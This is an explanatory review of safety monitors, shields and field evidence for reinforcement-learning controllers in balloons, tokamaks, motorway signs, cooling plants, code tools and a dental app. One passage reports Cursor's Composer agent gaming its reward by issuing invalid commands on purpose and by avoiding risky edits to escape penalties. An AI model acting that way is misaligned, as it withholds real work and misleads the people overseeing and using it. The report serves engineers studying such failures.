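A monitor trained on past failures may miss new kinds of failure. Other monitors flag any input that differs from the training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe one that records the range of each neuron's values during training and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range. Others use a network trained to reconstruct camera images and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. One such monitor for self-driving cars predicted 77% of safety violations up to six seconds ahead.

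A controller can fail on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones safely. For example, the cart-pole controller that drifts off the track may pass only through states it often visited in training. SMARLA can encounter abstract states that were absent from its test episodes. The researchers ignored these states because there were few of them, but suggest stopping the system as a more cautious alternative.

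### Checking a certificate just ahead of the system

Verifying a neural certificate over every possible state can take too long, but any one run visits only a tiny part of the state space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the certificate only where the system might go next. At every step, their monitor uses the current state and the limits on the controller's commands to calculate a region containing every state the system could reach soon. If that region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the nearby part of the certificate's boundary piece by piece, much as Ren and colleagues' method does for the whole boundary. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a backup.

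They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a state of six numbers and a new command every 0.1 seconds. Looking up to 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. For comparison, verifying a certificate with eight layers of 16 units over the whole state space had not finished after two hours.

The monitor found more problems when it looked further ahead. With a faulty 16-layer certificate and 323 random starts, it raised an alarm in 5 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead, 68 at 120 steps and 181 at 200 steps. In the 142 runs without an alarm at 200 steps, the certificate was good enough for the part of the space that mattered.

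Henzinger and colleagues prove that passing a check guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for the next h seconds, provided that the calculated region contains all reachable states and each check finishes before the next observation. With observations every ε seconds, the check has to cover h + 2ε seconds. If a backup needs 5 seconds to work and observations arrive every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover 5.2 seconds. The 16 milliseconds is an average time per check, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time. Checks take longer near the certificate's boundary, where a delay is also most dangerous.

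### What each guard depends on

| Guard | Model | Sensing | Time | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Includes every result an action can have | Identifies the right state | Shield responds before each action | Exists in every state the shield treats as safe |
| Backup controller | Describes motion under the backup | Errors stay within the margin | Switch happens before it is too late | Backup works from the switching point |
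| Safety filter | Describes how actions change h | Measures h accurately | Calculation finishes at every step | Some possible action satisfies the condition |
| SMARLA | None, but new failures must resemble old ones | Controller's inputs and Q-values remain comparable | Alarm leaves time to respond | A separate component must supply it |
| Local certificate check | Predicted region contains all reachable states | Current state is accurate | Check finishes before the next observation | A separate backup must supply it |

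The braking car shows how a guard with a correct proof can fail. On a wet road that halves the braking force, a car that starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle still hits it at 14 metres per second. On a dry road, if the sensor overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Engineers can build worst-case braking and sensor errors into the margin, but the guard will then intervene more often on good roads.

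Delay is a particular problem for guards that interpret complex scenes. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

Sometimes no safe action exists. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield is then possible, and the practical solution is to lower the requirement. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kim, Corsi and colleagues check in advance that their shield can find a safe action in every state. In their tests, the shield enforced safety without reducing the policy's success rate.

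### Guards after retraining

The drone's shield depends on the grid, the wind and the rule against hitting the building. Retraining the network changes none of these, so the same proof covers the new network, even if it keeps learning in use. The team should still retest performance after retraining, because the new network may choose blocked actions more often and complete fewer deliveries. If the team installs a heavier battery that changes how the drone flies, it has to repeat the proof.

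SMARLA depends on one controller's Q-values. Suppose a team retrains a cart-pole controller with every reward doubled, and it learns the same behaviour. A Q-value of 10 becomes 20, so dividing by d = 0.11 and rounding gives 182 instead of 91. The monitor may then classify familiar situations as new or match them to different ones, even though the controller acts as before. Ordinary retraining can shift the Q-values less predictably, so the team needs new test episodes, including failures, to check the monitor and probably retrain it. Monitors that record the ranges of a network's neuron activations have the same problem, but one that examines only camera images can remain useful if the new network was trained on similar images.

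## Evidence from deployed and continually learning systems

Most published evidence about deployed reinforcement-learning controllers comes from the teams that built them. These teams usually compare the new controller's performance with an older one's and seldom measure how often the new one fails dangerously. The six systems in the table differ in how much their policies change after release.

| System | What the controller decides | Policy in use | Status |
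|---|---|---|---|
| Loon's stratospheric balloons | Whether to go up or down | Frozen | In production by 2020, ended 2021 |
| EXL-50U fusion device | Voltage of one magnet coil | Frozen | Research prototype, 2026 |
| Interstate 24 near Nashville | Speed limits on 67 signs, every 30 seconds | Frozen between releases | In operation since March 2024 |
| Cooling plants at two sites | 12 settings, every five minutes | Retrained daily | Two trials of three months each |
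| Cursor's programming tools | Suggestions and edits to a user's code | New version every few hours | In production |
| Oralytics dental app | Whether to send a toothbrushing prompt, twice a day | Updated weekly | Clinical trial, 2023–24 |

### Balloons and fusion plasmas

Loon used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines, so they steered by rising or sinking into a different wind. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), an account by Loon's technical head, describes how the team trained a policy on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight and wrapped it in a safety layer. In July 2019 the team flew two balloons near each other above Peru, one with the learned controller and one with the old controller. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target.

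The result from a single pair of flights could easily have been luck, so the team flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, or nearly 3,000 flight hours. They chose a place where the old controller was known to do well. The learned controller kept its balloons within 50 km of the target more often and used less power, and Loon moved it into normal operation.

This is good evidence about navigation but weak evidence about rare failures. Even if nothing serious went wrong in those 3,000 hours, the failure rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours by the 3/n rule. At that rate, Loon's longest flight, which lasted 312 days, would be expected to have about seven failures. Candido reports no failure rate for either controller.

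Fusion experiments have even less operating time to learn from. A tokamak holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and a tall plasma drifts up or down unless a controller corrects it. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulation reconstructed from one discharge (a single firing of the machine). They tested it on reconstructions of other discharges and then ran it on the real device.

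The policy had control only during a set window, which lasted 200 milliseconds in one example, and the usual controller ran the rest of the discharge. The policy kept the plasma stable in its window in more than ten discharges. In seven discharges that the team chose as representative, the average error was typically 1–5 mm, comparable to the usual controller's, and the policy drove the coil less hard than that controller did.

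The real runs were necessary because the simulation needed large corrections. To match two recorded discharges, the team multiplied the simulated position reading by 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other, and added noise. Without these corrections, the simulation of the second discharge tended to swing widely or lose control, although the real plasma had stayed within bounds.

The experiment does not show whether the policy would prevent disruptions, in which the machine loses the plasma. Disruptions ended 95 of 251 discharges in a recent period, and vertical drift caused 77% of those disruptions. Ten successful windows are too few to rule out frequent failures, and a policy that works for 200 milliseconds may still fail later in the discharge.

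Several other tokamaks have run learned controllers. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the first use of reinforcement learning for magnetic control on DIII-D, where the controllers reached their targets from the first discharge without further tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) also lists magnetic control on TCV, EAST and HL-3.

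Adishchev and colleagues have run their own controller only in simulation, but their results show how much the choice of examples can affect a controller's apparent success. In the three discharges they use as illustrations, the controller formed the intended plasma shape and held it to the end. Across 1,024 scenarios spread evenly over the range of targets, it succeeded in only 58%. In the third of scenarios with the highest target currents, it succeeded in 28%. They believe that some of those targets are physically unreachable, which would mean that the controller didn't cause every failure.

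*LeLaR* (2025) describes the first in-orbit demonstration of a learned controller for pointing a satellite. The team trained the controller entirely in simulation, then compared its performance in orbit with its performance in simulation and with that of the satellite's default controller.

### Speed limits on a motorway

The Nashville system has the most detailed public record of a frozen policy in daily use. Its electronic signs warn drivers of slow traffic ahead by lowering the speed limit in steps. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning...*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that they trained the policy on eight simulated signs along seven miles of road, then tested it on 34 signs over 17 miles with different traffic and different numbers of drivers obeying the limits. Next they fed it live sensor data without posting its decisions, and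 corrected what looked wrong. The policy began controlling the signs on 8 March 2024.

The policy's chosen speed limits pass through several rules before they appear on the signs. One rule removes any choice more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign down the road, so that drivers never face a sudden drop. Others enforce the legal maximum, smooth out a single high limit between two lower ones, and keep the posted limit near the actual traffic speed. The traffic authority wanted that last rule partly because such limits are easy to explain to motorists, even though it rules out cleverer ways of dissolving traffic waves. The team suggests extracting a simpler policy from the network in future to understand the network's logic.

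Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controls the signs without correction up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes signs with a lower legal maximum, because the policy had no information about that limit. With all signs included, the share is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. In peak hours, when the warnings matter most, the share is 93% westbound and 86.5% eastbound with the lower-maximum signs excluded.

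The team measured the warnings on a four-mile stretch of road covered by 276 cameras. They worked out what drivers would have encountered on 15 weekday mornings and counted how often a vehicle that slowed below 30 mph had first passed a 30 mph sign.

| Controller | Sensors used to judge it | Slowdowns correctly warned of | Warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Its own roadside radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
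| Learned policy | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Previous rules | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |

The policy missed 2% of slowdowns when evaluated with the radar that supplies its input, but 11.4% when evaluated with cameras. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, so the same brief slowdowns are missing from both the policy's input and the radar-based evaluation. When the team gave the policy camera data as input, it missed 6%. Nearly half of the misses therefore came from the radar data, and retraining alone might not have removed them.

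The learned policy did much better than the old rules, but the comparison slightly favours the learned policy because the rules ran in the background. The team therefore judged the rules on traffic that had responded to the learned policy's signs.

The crash figures are much harder to interpret. The abstract gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate. The detailed results compare the year before the signs began operating, in June 2023, with the year after:

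| | Crashes per month, year before | Crashes per month, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs showing a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs showing the normal maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the gap between −14% and +12%. If crashes would otherwise have risen by 12% everywhere, the gap roughly measures the signs' benefit. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so some increase was likely. But the total hardly changed, and if crashes are independent, a fall from 18.4 to 15.8 would happen by chance about one time in eight. Crashes caused by an earlier crash halved, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, which is too large a drop for chance alone to explain.

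None of these figures measures the learned policy alone. The policy controlled the signs for less than a third of the second year, and the old rules controlled them before that. The team pooled the two periods to get a larger sample and calls the results preliminary.

Learned traffic-light control has less field evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a learned controller cut average delay by 11–32% at one simulated junction, but lists several problems to solve before such controllers are ready for use on real roads.

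### Cooling plants that retrain every day

Large buildings make cold water in a plant with several chillers, pumps and cooling towers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of a controller for these plants at a university and at a building with shops and flats. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so the controller learned from the plants' own records. Ten networks predict how much energy each possible set of settings would use over the next 15 minutes, and whether it would break a limit such as a maximum water temperature. The controller discards settings that look likely to break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of decisions it tries a promising alternative to gain information.

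The most serious fault appeared before the networks were reliable. They predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the controller's actions. The old rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings, so weather and demand were enough to predict energy use. A controller cannot use such a model to choose between actions, even if the model's average error is small.

The team found the fault with unit tests for the model. Engineers wrote down a few dozen relationships that any good model should reproduce, such as that running two chillers at low demand uses more energy than running one. Each test changes one action in a recorded situation and compares the change in the model's prediction with the expected change. The team came to decide whether to release a new model mainly by its average result. To pass the tests, they cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and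 trained only on data from the learned controller, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data. Some changes increased the ordinary prediction error.

These tests also serve as a simple explanation of the model, because they show an engineer how it predicts the plant will respond. They cover only relationships that the engineers already knew.

In the field trial, the learned and old controllers ran each plant on alternate days. The team excluded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The energy savings grew during the trial, but that could reflect more data, software fixes or cooler weather, and three months were too short to test these explanations separately.

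The old rule-based controller took over whenever the learned controller broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the learned controller off by hand, but only the plant's operator could switch it back on. These handovers revealed mistakes in the requirements. The plant managers had never had to write down all their limits, and some of the 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements contradicted each other. In other cases, the old controller was taking sensible actions that the learned controller was not allowed to take.

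*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their algorithm as similar to the one used in that system. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since both systems choose actions by searching through predictions.

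The figure most often quoted for Google, a 40% cut in cooling energy, dates from 2016 and came from a system that made recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and co-workers later criticised the figure because others could not reproduce it. It also cites Zhan and co-workers, who reported savings of 14–21% in a working data centre in 2025 with a policy learned from recorded data. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports smaller savings at a tropical facility, 3% at full load and 5.5% at part load, and describes use in large data centres as still at an early stage.

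### Learning from users

Cursor makes a code editor that suggests the programmer's next change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they train it on what users accept. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

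0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the best policy shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the current version, so the team releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

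The company later used the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version every five hours, after regression tests. In a comparison run with live users, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

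Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training program discarded examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer issued invalid commands on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Composer then learned to ask the user a question whenever an edit looked risky, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The share of replies with an edit fell steadily until the team noticed the decline on a monitoring chart and changed the reward.

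The comparison with users might not have caught the second problem, because an agent can raise the share of its edits that survive by avoiding risky edits, without writing better code. A team that uses a reward to train a live system therefore needs to track measures outside that reward, such as how often the agent makes an edit.

Medical researchers have taken a stricter approach. Oralytics is a phone app that reminds people to brush their teeth and learns when a reminder helps. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a trial of it in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. In the trial, 79 people each took part for 70 days, and the algorithm updated every Sunday using everyone's data. Trial rules discourage changes to a treatment once it has begun, but the team could not freeze the policy, so they registered the learning procedure in advance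 and let only its parameters change.

They also planned for faults. Every morning the system sent each phone a schedule for the full 70 days, so a phone that lost its connection could follow the last one it received. If the system could not build a schedule, it sent each reminder with a probability of 50%. If new data were damaged, it stored them but did not learn from them. The trial used all three fallbacks, but none could repair the records of seven participants, which an engineering fault had spoiled.

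*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) adds that the team kept the chance of a reminder within a fixed range. This limits how much any update can change what a participant receives and keeps some variety in the data for later analysis. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that faults in such systems can spread quickly and unnoticed without dedicated monitoring.

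### Why a test result expires

A test result describes a particular policy in particular surroundings, and either can change, as both did in the cooling trials. The temperature sensors in some chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared water pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set those chillers to 47°F, which made the pipe's sensor read 45°F. If a technician then recalibrates the chillers' sensors, the same setting produces water at 47°F and exceeds the limit, even though the policy hasn't changed. If the pipe's sensor was the faulty one, the water was already above the limit before the recalibration.

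A policy that keeps learning can correct for the new calibration, but then the old tests no longer apply to it. The time between updates limits how much testing is possible. A cooling plant controller that is retrained daily makes about 300 decisions between updates. Even if all of them were independent and correct, they would show only that the error rate is below 1%. Cursor's code completion handles over 400 million requests a day, so its developers can measure small changes within an hour. Frequent updates are much easier to check when each error does little harm and users produce a lot of data.

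Training a policy on new conditions can also wipe out its performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that this is more dangerous when the agent is acting while it learns. The forgetting may stay hidden until the old conditions return. For example, a cooling controller that retrains on summer data may seem to work well until the first cold week. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) measures forgetting in standard learners on cart-pole and a running robot. It proposes storing separate policies for different physical conditions and leaves a comparison with other remedies to future work.

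Agents can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent played a repeating sequence of Atari games and became progressively worse at learning them. A team that tests only the current policy would miss this, because the policy may still perform well until conditions change.

### Testing whether an agent can adapt

In 2022, Biagiola and Tonella published a method for testing, before release, whether a trained agent can adapt to a changed environment. The method changes physical properties of the environment, such as the length of the pole in cart-pole, and lets the agent continue learning there. It then checks whether the agent reaches the required performance in the new environment and, if so, whether it still succeeds in the original one.

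To find the boundary between changes the agent can and can't adapt to, the method increases the change until adaptation fails, then repeatedly halves the gap between the largest success and the smallest failure. For example, if an agent adapts to a pole of twice the original length but not four times, the next test uses three times the length, and the one after that uses 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the result. When two properties are varied, the results form a map of the combinations to which the agent adapts, and a second map shows where it adapts without losing its old skill. A developer can compare these maps with the changes expected in use before deciding whether to leave learning switched on.

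Halving the gap makes sense only if smaller changes are easier to adapt to than larger ones, which may not be true when several properties interact. Learning also depends on chance, so an agent near the boundary may adapt with one random seed and fail with another. A successful result describes the agent after it has adapted and gives little information about its failures along the way. A simulated walking robot that falls 200 times before it masters a heavier load still counts as having adapted, but few owners would accept that many falls from a real robot.

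### Explaining software that adapts itself

Software can use reinforcement learning to adjust itself, for instance by adding servers when a website gets busy. An engineer who sees an odd decision needs to know whether the reward is wrong or the policy is still learning. XRL-DINE (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) uses reward decomposition for this purpose. Software that makes thousands of decisions a day would produce more explanations than anyone could read, so XRL-DINE shows only selected moments.

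The tool marks decisions where the policy's values for different actions were nearly equal, and moments when the expected value of one part of the reward was at a high or low. It also shows how much each part contributed to the choice. If a website keeps removing servers during busy hours, the display might show that the cost of servers outweighs slow responses in nearly every decision, which would suggest that the problem is in the reward.

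Metzger and colleagues later tested XRL-DINE with 54 software engineers, measuring how well they performed tasks with it and how useful and easy to use they found it. It was wise to collect both kinds of data, because ratings matched performance poorly in the Ms. Pac-Man study.

Engineers can also use counterfactual states, the altered situations described earlier. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, tested four ways to generate them in a simulation of a bike-sharing scheme, where the policy moves bikes between five stations. Each method found a counterfactual state for 99 of 100 decisions. One used a neural network that took about 14 hours to train and then generated each state in under a millisecond, but 18% of its states were impossible, such as a station with more bikes than spaces. The other three searched the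 simulator and found only states that could arise, but each state took between 35 seconds and three minutes to find.

The slower searches are the better choice for a policy that changes faster than an explanation network can be trained. If a new version arrives every five hours, a network that needs 14 hours of training will always describe an old one. The searches work with any version, provided that the team has a simulator it can reset to a chosen state. With either method, the team has to record which version made each decision and keep that version, or it may explain a mistake using a policy that didn't make it.

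### Release and rollback

*LC-Opt* (2025), a set of practice tasks for data-centre cooling, proposes releasing a policy in stages. First, a team develops the policy and its safety limits in simulation, then tests it with real control hardware. The policy then runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data and computes decisions that the system records but does not carry out. Finally, the policy controls a growing part of the real plant. The Nashville team used most of these stages. Before each release, it also ran the new software on live data for about a month and checked it against a list of required responses. It had made 16 releases by December 2024.

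Shadow mode can safely reveal a policy's strange decisions and software faults because its output has no effect. Its main weakness is that, for the same reason, it cannot show how errors build up in a closed loop. If the policy would slowly overheat a room, the recorded data will not show it, because the old controller keeps the room cool. Only the last stage can show how errors build up, so it should begin where a mistake does little harm and an operator can intervene.

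Regression tests rerun a fixed set of cases on each new version. With frequent releases, even a good set will eventually miss a fault. At one release every five hours, a team makes 144 releases in 30 days. If each release has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one in that month is 76%. Comparing each version only with the one before it also misses slow decline. Fifty successive losses of 1%, each too small to notice, compound to a loss of 39%. A team can catch this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

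Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the new one performs badly. For a frozen policy, this requires the old weights and the software that prepared their inputs. For a learning system, the team also has to remove or correct the data that caused the problem, much as Oralytics kept damaged records out of its updates. Otherwise those data stay in the system's records, and the next update may reproduce the fault.

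Restoring the old policy does not undo the new policy's effects on the environment. If the new policy has let a building overheat, the old one starts with a hot building, which it may never have handled before. Deciding when to roll back is therefore similar to the switching decision in a Simplex system.

### What current rules accept

Aviation regulators accept frozen components more readily than ones that keep learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes learned AI, which no longer changes, from learning AI, which changes in operation. Engineers can assess a learned component before use and treat each update as a new version. A learning component would also need continuing assurance in service, and the agency plans to gain experience with learned components first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper of March 2024 covers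 only models that stay frozen after approval and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Both documents are guidance and are not binding on their own.

Medical-device law in the United States already allows some changes after approval. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The agency's guidance recommends that a plan describe:

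- the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, including the performance each version must reach
- the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control those risks

A change outside the plan may need a new application. The guidance is not binding, but the statute behind it is in force.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include safety components in the management of road traffic. Such a system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market and another after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce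 the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, and Article 72 requires them to monitor the system in use.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin on different dates. Those for most high-risk systems were originally set to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as road traffic, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

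Under both American and European rules, a developer can get approval for a way of changing the controller, as long as the limits are clear beforehand. Oralytics comes close to this model because its team fixed the learning procedure, the range of its decisions and the fallbacks before the trial began. Daily retraining of a cooling controller could also fit if each release had to pass the unit tests. The changes that engineers made to the limits and software during the cooling trials would be harder to approve in advance because the engineers were responding to unforeseen problems.
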